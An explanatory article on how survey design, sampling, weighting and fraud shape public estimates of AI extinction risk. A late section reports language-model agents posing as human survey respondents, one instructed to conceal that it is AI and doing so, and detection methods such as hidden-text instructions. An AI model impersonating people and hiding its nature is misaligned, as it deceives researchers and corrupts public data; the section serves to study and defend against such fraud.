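AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, tried several kinds of answer box in a survey published in September 2024. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the survey "small and scrappy". Katja Grace and Nathan Young questioned about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. They recruited participants through Positly, a service that finds people for online studies. As far as AI Impacts could recall, participants only had to be in America.

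Respondents had to suppose that humanity develops very advanced AI, then estimate the probability that this would make humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". The mean answer was 24% and the median was 11%.

Neither figure is the probability that AI will wipe people out. Someone who answered 24%, but thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone would build very advanced AI, would put the overall risk at 12%, which includes the chance that humanity loses power but survives.

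Respondents typed a number into a text box, moved a slider or clicked a button showing a range, such as 5–25%. People who got buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" brought low probabilities to mind and made them seem socially acceptable, and Grace agreed. Someone facing an empty text box may never consider 0.5%. The buttons' effect is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have been shown.

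With buttons, researchers also have to choose how to turn a range such as "5–25%" into a single number before they can average the answers. When AI Impacts calculated how far people's answers moved, it used something like the geometric mean of each range. For 5–25%, that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. The choice matters even more for the lowest button, because the geometric mean of 0 and 1 is 0, so researchers who use it have to pick a lower limit above zero.

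### Why the mean is twice the median

A few high answers pull up the mean, because answers can be far above the typical one but can't be below zero. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 12, 20, 50, 50 and 90%. Their mean is 23.9% and their median is 11%, almost exactly the figures AI Impacts found. The three people who answered 50% or more account for four-fifths of the total.

Differences among the low answers barely affect the mean or median. If the two people who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would fall by 0.2 percentage points and the median wouldn't change. Yet someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has a very different view of AI from someone who thinks it is one in a hundred.

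Rethink Priorities found the same lopsided pattern in 2023 when it asked Americans about the probability of extinction from AI this century. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26% (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*). A journalist could truthfully report that Americans on average see a one-in-four chance of extinction, or that their most common answer is one in a hundred. The median is usually the safer summary because a handful of people who answer 99% can't move it much. But even a median of 15% seems high given how little most Americans worry about AI from day to day.

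One reader of the AI Impacts post doubted that people believed the probabilities they gave, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The doubt is fair, although people can believe in a danger without dwelling on it.

### Fifty per cent as "don't know"

Some high answers may not be estimates. In everyday speech "fifty-fifty" often means "who knows?", but a survey that asks for a percentage records it as a belief that the event has a 50% chance of happening. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious excess of answers at 50. They traced the excess to open-ended questions, in which people supply their own number.

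Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that no one can know the chances. Questions about extinction from AI should produce even more of these answers, because people know much less about superintelligence than about their own health.

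In the invented example, two of the ten people answered 50%. If both meant "no idea," leaving out their answers lowers the mean from 23.9% to 17.4% and the median from 11% to 7.5%.

Answers pile up less at 0%, 50% and 100% when people mark a probability on a line instead of typing it in a box. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to a text box, a line from 0% to 100%, or a similar line with a magnifier that opened after the first click. The questions covered death, flu and heart disease. Those three values made up about 31% of answers with the text box and 5% with either line.

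Much of that drop occurred because the lines recorded two decimal places and few people click on exactly 50.00. When answers were rounded to whole numbers, the share of the three answers still fell from 32% to 15% with the plain line and 20% with the magnifier. The share of 50% answers alone fell by 4 or 5 percentage points. The improvement was greatest among people who scored low on a numeracy test. However, the average probabilities did not differ systematically between the answer formats, so for these health questions the text box distorted the spread of answers more than the average.

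Some people who answer 50% do mean an even chance rather than "don't know". Analysts can estimate how many don't by comparing the share of respondents who chose 50% with the shares who chose nearby round numbers. If 15% chose 50% and about 4% chose each of the neighbouring round numbers, roughly 11% of the sample probably did not mean an even chance. Asking everyone who answers 50% a follow-up question would be more reliable and would take a few seconds.

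### Percentages and odds

The differences between text boxes, sliders and buttons are small compared with a result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says it also surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

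The 912 graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after reading ten examples of probabilities. The examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and included death by lightning (1 in 300,000).

| Who answered | Form of the answer | Human extinction by 2100 (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (median) |
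|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates | 1 in X, after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), pointed out that the graduates' estimate of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million. Their estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates for AI differed by only a factor of eight.

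Taken literally, the odds imply that the typical graduate thought AI was a third as likely to end humanity this century as a random baby was to become president. The percentages imply that the typical graduate thought AI was 6,000 times more likely to end humanity than lightning was to kill any given person. Probably few people held either view before the institute asked.

This is partly because people rarely see percentages below 1%. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067. Somebody who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will probably type 1 or 2 instead, because these look like very small percentages. Odds remind people of lotteries, where very small chances are normal, and respondents can make their estimate ten times smaller by adding a zero.

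People also react differently to the same risk in the two formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a 5% chance generally seems less risky than "1 in 20 people". If 1 in 20 sounds alarming, a person who isn't alarmed will choose longer odds. This effect would make estimates lower in the odds format, as observed, but it could hardly account for a factor of 750,000 on its own.

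Another possibility is that the examples caused much of the drop. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and somebody who has just read about lightning may treat 1 in 300,000 as the standard for an unlikely event. To separate the two influences, a survey could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and within each format show them either rare examples or ordinary ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). The format would be responsible if the odds stayed tiny even with dice for comparison, and the examples would be responsible if percentages also fell sharply once people had read that lightning kills 0.0003% of us.

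Odds of 1 in X can also confuse people, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites research in which 20% of German and American participants could not pick out the biggest risk from 1%, 5% and 10%, and almost 30% could not do so from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. College graduates probably do better, but some of the institute's respondents may have typed a large X to express a large risk, or a small X to express a small one.

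It would be tempting to treat the odds as people's real belief and the percentages as an exaggeration of it. People do tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and the same paper describes research in which this distortion follows a pattern in the log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and in a simple version of the pattern the reported log-odds are a fixed fraction g of the true log-odds:

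log(odds reported) = g × log(odds believed)

With g = ½, a person reports the square root of the odds they believe in, so 1 in 15 million becomes about 1 in 3,900. That is a severe distortion, but the reported figure is still far below 1 in 20. Reaching 1 in 20 would require a g of about 0.18, which would mean that people's answers hardly respond to what they believe. More plausibly, most respondents had no settled probability in mind and constructed one in response to the version of the question they were asked.

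A two-step question might do better than either format. Respondents mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%, and only those who mark a point between 0% and 1% see an enlarged version of that range. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe earlier research in which this produced fewer answers of exactly 0% and improved predictions of people's attitudes and reported behaviour. Showing everyone the enlarged range from the start may push answers down, the same problem as with the low buttons in the AI Impacts survey. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's topics for future research.

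The comparison covered only the public. Experts who have thought about extinction for years and superforecasters who regularly work with probabilities should be harder to sway. But the effect on the public was a factor of 750,000, so even a much weaker effect could greatly change experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

### Moving the number with an argument

If answers depend so heavily on the answer box, a respondent may give a different answer without having changed their mind. AI Impacts asked each respondent its question twice. In between, the respondent read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.

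In the main round, 20% of respondents raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Leaving out the control argument, the average rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. A sign test shows how much weight the 20% and 15% can bear. It ignores everyone who stayed put and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Of 500 people, 100 moved up and 75 moved down:

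z = (100 − 75) / √(100 + 75) ≈ 1.9

If the arguments had no effect, about one survey in 17 would still have a split at least this uneven, so the result is weak evidence of a shift. The percentages are rounded, so z could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2, depending on the exact counts.

Some of the movement was probably accidental. People with sliders moved more often in both directions, and Grace pointed out that it's hard to select the same number again if you don't remember it. She was more surprised that people with buttons moved about as often as people with text boxes, since changing ranges should take a bigger change of opinion. But someone whose estimate stayed at about 5% could click "1–5%" the first time and "5–25%" the second, which would count as a rise from about 2% to 11% when using the ranges' geometric means.

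The first round had given the opposite result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, even though many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers eventually attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic. The counterargument underneath is that the same is true of anything that empowers people, so AI is not unusually dangerous.

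The sign test for the first round gives a z of −2.6, which is stronger evidence than the main round provides, despite the tiny sample. People in later rounds who saw no counterarguments moved upward overall. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the rounds could have differed in other ways, but their explanation is reasonable.

The survey also included a control argument unrelated to danger, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, and all eleven average ratings fell between 2 and 3. It ranked third from last at raising the probabilities respondents gave.

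AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument. A more charitable reading is that people answered the question literally. The claim that AI will change music production is convincing, and respondents rated how compelling the argument was without being told what it should compel them to believe. On either reading, a high rating is poor evidence that an argument has made people more worried. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability of extinction from 26% to 0%.

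The rankings are also fragile. If the researchers divided the main sample evenly, about 45 people read each argument. With 20% of them raising their estimates, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so an argument could easily gain or lose several places by chance. Arguments about human processes getting out of control were the most effective at raising probabilities, ahead of those about dangerous new AI agents.

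The appeal to expert opinion did worst, and a simple explanation is anchoring. People were told that experts give substantial credence to extinction, with 5% as the example, so anyone who had already answered 11% or 24% learned that the experts were less pessimistic than they were.

### Noise, trends and differences between groups

People's probability estimates are often informative in other fields, though a sceptic could reasonably conclude that these ones are noise. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite the US Health and Retirement Study, in which older Americans' average estimates of their chances of survival came close to official life tables, and individuals' estimates predicted who would live. In their own Dutch survey, older people gave higher probabilities of dying under all three answer formats.

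Those respondents knew their age, their diagnoses and whether they smoked, and their answers could eventually be compared with what happened. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI. The research shows that ordinary people can express a belief they hold as a percentage, but not that they hold one about superintelligence.

In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. A steady risk of 5% per century would add up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, over five centuries, so the 100-year and 500-year estimates are roughly consistent. The 5% also matches the estimate for 2100 from graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. But the match may only show that 5% is many people's idea of a small percentage, since the graduates no longer gave that figure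 when they answered in odds.

The Cultural Cognition Project (2011), which studies how people's values shape their perception of risk, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the level of a risk rating means little in itself, but that a large gap between groups answering the same question reflects a real difference in attitude. For example, egalitarians and people who favour hierarchy rate the risk of climate change very differently. Applied to AI, this would mean ignoring the 24% and checking whether women give higher probabilities than men, or whether answers have risen since last year.

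Comparing groups' mean answers works only if the groups use the scale in the same way. Two groups could differ even if people with an opinion answer 15% on average in both. If a fifth of the people in one group have no idea and answer 50%, that group's mean is 22%. If only a tenth do so in the other, its mean is 18.5%. The 3.5-point gap reflects a difference in knowledge or numeracy, not in how dangerous people think AI is. The same problem affects trends. As more people learn about AI, fewer will default to 50%, so the mean could fall even as the public becomes more worried.

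Comparisons between the public and forecasters are particularly risky. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The public's figure for this limited disaster was half the superforecasters', whereas in 2022 the graduates' figure for extinction from AI was about five times the superforecasters'.

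Both gaps may be real, and the surveys involved different people four years apart. But we would also expect these gaps if the public overstates small probabilities and understates large ones. The public would then look more alarmed than forecasters when asked about extinction, and less alarmed when asked about something more likely.

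## Who answers, and how prior concern decides it

Careful wording and a good answer box can't correct for differences between the people who respond to a survey and the people who don't. With AI, the two groups are especially likely to differ in prior concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to open the survey, finish it, or attend a talk where researchers hand one out.

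### Probability and opt-in samples

To draw a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from a list that covers almost everybody, such as a country's home addresses. According to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Pew mails invitations to the chosen addresses, and nobody can join its panel uninvited.

An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who may have answered an advertisement offering rewards for surveys. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) describes selecting respondents from an opt-in panel so that together they resemble adult American citizens, but people who never joined the panel could not be selected.

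The labels on published polls can hide this. Scripps News (2026) called its October poll on AI in politics a "random double-opt-in" survey. Talker Research, which ran the poll, explains in *Process + methodology* that double opt-in is a way of checking that a recruit's email address is genuine. It also recruits people who are busy with something else online and will answer questions for a virtual reward. Neither recruitment method gives every voter a known chance of taking part. The label "representative" is no more reliable. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 14 claimed a representative sample, and they didn't agree on what the word meant.

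Random invitation seems to improve accuracy. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 people, on questions with known answers, and found the opt-in samples about half as accurate. But many of the people pollsters invite never reply, and pollsters who know each person's chance of being invited still don't know their chance of answering. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the industry should stop treating random recruitment as a guarantee of quality. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample, but Pew partly agrees. It accepts that opt-in polls can match probability polls on what adults as a whole think, and that some badly weighted probability polls have missed recent elections by a wide margin.

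### What the margin of error covers

If chance alone decides who is in a sample, 95% of samples will give a result within this distance of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is largest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually quote that maximum. For 1,000 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points.

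Scripps News reported a margin of error of 2.2 points for a survey of 1,000 registered voters, which is too small. The standard formula gives 2.2 points for about 2,000 people. With 1,000, it gives 2.2 only for results near 15% or 85%. That roughly fits the 83% of these voters who worried about AI's effect on government institutions, but the margin for the 57% who worried about their physical safety is 3.1 points. Somebody may have copied the figure from a larger survey.

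YouGov Blue reported a margin of error of 3.7 points for a poll of 1,000 people run for Demand Progress, a campaign group with a stake in the answers. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, so the wider margin implies an allowance for weighting. When a sample has too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each young man more than once, and the result depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the design effect, which CFP Board's *AmeriSpeak project methods and transparency report* defines as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. For the YouGov Blue poll it is (3.7 / 3.1)², or about 1.4, so 1,000 weighted interviews were as precise as roughly 700 unweighted ones. Probability panels also lose precision through weighting. The Marquette Law School Poll's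 *Methodology Statement* (2026) gives a margin of 3.4 points for 982 adults, a design effect of about 1.2.

The Scripps poll's smaller margin doesn't show that it was more precise, because YouGov Blue counted a source of uncertainty that Talker apparently left out. Neither margin covers people the panel never reached, people who declined, misleading questions or false answers. Calculating a margin for an opt-in poll also means treating the sample as random, although nobody drew it at random. Some pollsters acknowledge this by giving the margin another name. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a "credibility interval" of 2.9 points for 1,100 likely voters, close to the 2.95 points given by the ordinary margin-of-error formula.

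### When worried people answer more often

The size of the error from self-selection follows from a short calculation. Give each person in the population a value y, which is 1 if they are highly concerned and 0 if they aren't, and a probability r of responding. People enter the sample in proportion to r, so the expected share of highly concerned respondents, in a large sample, is mean(r × y) / mean(r). The true share is mean(y). The covariance of r and y is defined as mean(r × y) − mean(r) × mean(y), so subtracting the true share from the sample's share leaves

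bias = cov(r, y) / mean(r)

If willingness to respond is unrelated to concern, the covariance between them is zero and the sample's estimate is right on average, however few people reply. If concerned people respond more readily, the sample overstates concern.

Suppose that 33% of a population is highly concerned, the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC News poll. Highly concerned people respond at a rate of 6% and everyone else at 3%. Out of 100,000 invitations, 33,000 go to highly concerned people, of whom 1,980 reply, and 67,000 go to others, of whom 2,010 reply. Highly concerned people therefore make up 49.6% of respondents, 16.6 points more than their share of the population. The formula gives the same bias, with a covariance of 0.0066 and an average response rate of 0.0399.

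With 3,990 respondents, the pollster would report this as 50%, give or take 1.6 points. More invitations would shrink only the margin of error, because the formula for the bias doesn't include the number of respondents.

Low response rates are dangerous because dividing by a small average response rate magnifies the effect of any difference between the groups. If the two groups responded at 60% and 57%, the gap would still be three points, but the survey would find 34% highly concerned, which is almost exactly right. When hardly anyone replies, a similarly small gap can make one group twice as likely to respond as the other.

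General-purpose polls are partly protected against over-representing people worried about AI, because an invitation that doesn't mention AI gives those people no special reason to accept. A questionnaire on a website about AI risk lacks this protection. Surveys can also under-represent worried people, if those who find the subject frightening close the page when it comes up.

### Why weighting may not help

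Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up is wrong. Whether it also corrects the answers depends on why the make-up went wrong.

Suppose the same population is split in half by age, with 50% of older people and 16% of younger people highly concerned, which again makes 33% overall. In the first case, older people respond at 6% and younger people at 3%, whatever they think of AI. The raw sample then has too many older people and shows 38.7% highly concerned. Weighting by age so that each half counts equally fully corrects the figure to 33%.

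Now suppose instead that response depends on concern rather than age, with worried people replying at 6% and everyone else at 3%. The raw figure is 49.6%, as before, but weighting by age lowers it only to 47.1%. Within the older half, 67% of respondents are concerned when the true share is 50%, and within the younger half, 28% are concerned when the true share is 16%. Weighting by age can't correct these errors because it changes only how much each half counts. Weighting by sex and party as well would fail for the same reason, unless those characteristics accounted for the link between worrying and replying.

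A pollster would do better to weight on something closer to the cause, such as how much people follow AI news. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt-In Samples* (2023) says that online panels differ from the public in attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and cites earlier research in which adding political variables reduced bias. But weighting needs a reliable figure for the whole population, and no census counts people who follow AI news. Using more variables does not guarantee success either. Pew Research Center weighted all six of its comparison samples on 12 variables, including volunteering, religion, party and how often people use the internet, and the opt-in samples were still less accurate than the others.

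### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the lecture.

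Attendees answered anonymously on their phones. They estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints. There were 129 respondents beforehand and 113 afterwards, of whom 89 could be matched across the two surveys.

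Those 89 people gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, because it could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

The first number is the remarkable one because it was measured before Soares spoke. When AI Impacts asked Americans recruited online a similar question, the mean answer was 24%. Among 1,321 AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to self-selection. They also note that their question added the "unimpeded" condition, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and was asked more than two years later.

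Another of their questions allows a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll of July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence. If the national figure still held in 2026, people who agreed must have been

(0.93 / 0.07) / (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 5.7

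times as likely as other people to end up among the 89. That is far more than the factor of two in the invented example. Opinion has probably moved since 2023, which would lower the ratio. Harvard itself is a poor explanation, because only about 40% of the 273 undergraduates surveyed there in 2024 by Hirabayashi and colleagues agreed with the sentence, and just four of the 89 were undergraduates.

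In the survey after the event, people also reported how much they had already heard or read about the argument that AI threatens humanity, and only one had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
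| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average rise of six points therefore depends on who attended the talk. The same talk would have looked more persuasive with more newcomers in the audience, and might have looked useless with more experts, although the expert figure comes from two people changing their minds. The rise also depends on who completed both surveys. If the 40 people who completed only the first survey did not change their views, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would be 4.4 points.

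Familiarity with AI risk had no significant correlation with attendees' estimates before the event, so the well-read attendees apparently didn't pull up the starting figure. Academics and non-academics didn't differ significantly either. A pollster who weighted this audience to match the public's knowledge of AI risk, or its occupations, would therefore probably still have got something near 50%. All the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which no weighting variable captures.

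### People who make up their answers

Opt-in panels have a further problem because some members answer at random or give whatever answers get them to the reward fastest. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, looked for such respondents among 11,114 Americans who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. Of these, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. Altogether, 18% failed at least one of four such checks.

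These respondents distort results predictably, because they tend to say yes and favour answers near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, putting an answer first raised its share by an average of seven percentage points.

Bogus answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose 10% of a sample is bogus and all of them tick the most alarming answer. If half of the genuine respondents hold that view, the poll will show 55%, a small error. If only 5% hold it, the poll will show 14.5%, nearly three times the true share. Bogus answers therefore have little effect on a finding that most people are somewhat worried about AI, but they can greatly inflate the small share who call extinction almost certain.

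Results for young people need particular caution, because bogus respondents often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% did (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Weighting can make this worse. If a panel has too few young Hispanic adults, the pollster gives extra weight to everyone who claims to be one, including those who are lying.

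Mercer tried three ways of removing bad cases. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions from 7% to 1%. Sentry, a commercial screening service from CloudResearch, cut it to 2% but flagged nearly half the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised the share to 12%. This method excluded people who refused to give their details, and they were more honest on average than people who gave them.

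Screening out bogus respondents also exposed another error. Before any screening, the weighted poll had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, close to the real result. After screening, Harris led by three to seven points. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and the bogus respondents had masked this because most of them claimed to have voted for the winner. This error would have only a modest effect on estimates of concern about AI. In the ABC News poll, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, so even a sample that leaned toward Harris by seven points would overstate the national figure by less than one point.

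Bogus answers can also create a false trend. A report for the Bible Society claimed that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The society withdrew it in 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Any rise in concern about AI is therefore worth checking against a probability sample. However, to produce a rise like the one YouGov found on extinction, nearly 20 points among liberals alone, a great deal of fraud would have to be concentrated in one political group.

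### Language models as respondents

Trap questions catch people who answer carelessly without reading, but a language model reads the questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program around o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. For each survey, he gave it an age, education, income and party, a memory of its earlier answers, and about 500 words of instructions. It typed letter by letter, with spelling mistakes that matched its assigned education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and never claimed to have been to the moon. It nearly always declined tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

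Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 election. So few were needed because the race was close. If 1,000 people favoured AI safety over staying ahead of other countries by 73% to 23%, as respondents did in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, erasing the lead would take 500 fake respondents. Raising the "highly concerned" share from 33% to 36% would take only 47, so a modest trend would be much easier to fake than a majority.

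Showing that a program can pass does not show that such programs are present in real panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood never tested whether an agent could keep up an account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders couldn't verify these results because Prolific had not released its detector.

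Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by giving their tests for AI agents to 211 people in person. Seven of the 12 tests were useless, either because machines passed them or because humans failed them. The other five included typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text, which a program can read but a person can't see.

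| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

Some of the failures must be humans who pasted text or looked things up. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the in-person one, which is mildly reassuring about the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, since they used Prolific. Chatbot help is a separate problem, and probably a larger one in those surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Ticking "somewhat concerned" takes no help, but naming three possible causes of human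 extinction is the sort of task people give to a chatbot, which may well include AI in its answer.

Machine answers also matter more in surveys about AI than in surveys about ordinary consumer products. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed the tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. On MTurk, removing the failed responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly above the in-person group's average. Undetected agents, or the people who run them, could make the public look more relaxed about AI than it is.

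Each available defence has a gap. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking people not to use AI and tracking their keystrokes, and found that browser agents often disclosed that they were AI. Westwood's program was instructed to hide this, and did. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors catch simple copying but do little better than chance against agents that keep up a consistent persona. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were, but none whose designers did. An agent of the second kind took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Fraudsters would lose money on that for now, but an organisation that wanted to shift a poll might think $6 a response cheap.

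Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, expect platforms to use video, eye tracking and other physical checks to verify that respondents are human, and warn that people who refuse these checks will differ from those who accept them. In Mercer's voter-file test, some honest people quit when asked for their name and address. People who distrust AI may be especially unwilling to let a computer scan their face. If so, a panel that admitted only verified humans would understate concern.

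## Testing whether an argument changes minds

The Harvard audience's average estimate rose by six points in one evening, but some people might have given a different answer the second time whatever Soares had talked about. The effect of an argument on one person is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is how concerned the person is after hearing the argument, and Y(0) is how concerned they would have been at the same moment without hearing it. Nobody can observe both. Researchers therefore have to fill in Y(0) from somewhere, and the source they choose determines what can go wrong.

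| Design | Where Y(0) comes from | What can look like persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people afterwards whether they changed their mind | Their memory or imagination | The opinion they held all along, or politeness |
| Ask the same question before and after | Their earlier answer | Random changes, a reminder of the subject, or politeness |
| Compare randomly assigned groups | People who did not get the argument | Politeness, if people can tell what the researcher hopes for |

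### Asking people whether they changed their mind

Asking people whether something changed their opinion is quick and takes only one survey. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock argue that they were using the question to say that they supported Moore anyway. Reporting an opinion when asked how it changed is called response substitution.

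They tested the idea with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation affected their support for Cornish, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. They also described Cornish to other respondents, randomly including or omitting the accusation. Among Republicans, the accusation cut support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale. Among Democrats, the party that more often reported a change, the difference was only 0.02 points, presumably because few of them would have voted for him in the first place. According to the paper's *Errata*, self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 such comparisons.

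Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study of 100 people in the United States. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about AI risk, then said how it had affected their concern. 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. Wilson assigned the texts at random, but all four presented AI as dangerous, so there was no control group, and nobody stated their level of concern beforehand. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had been listening to Wilson talk about AI risk for months. Wilson says in the acknowledgements that some of them may have been too polite to object.

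In the AI Impacts survey, only 20% of respondents raised their estimate of the probability of extinction after reading an argument. That survey measured probability rather than concern and used different texts, which could explain some of the gap between its result and Wilson's. But we would also expect a gap like this if many of Wilson's readers meant that they were concerned, not that they had become more concerned.

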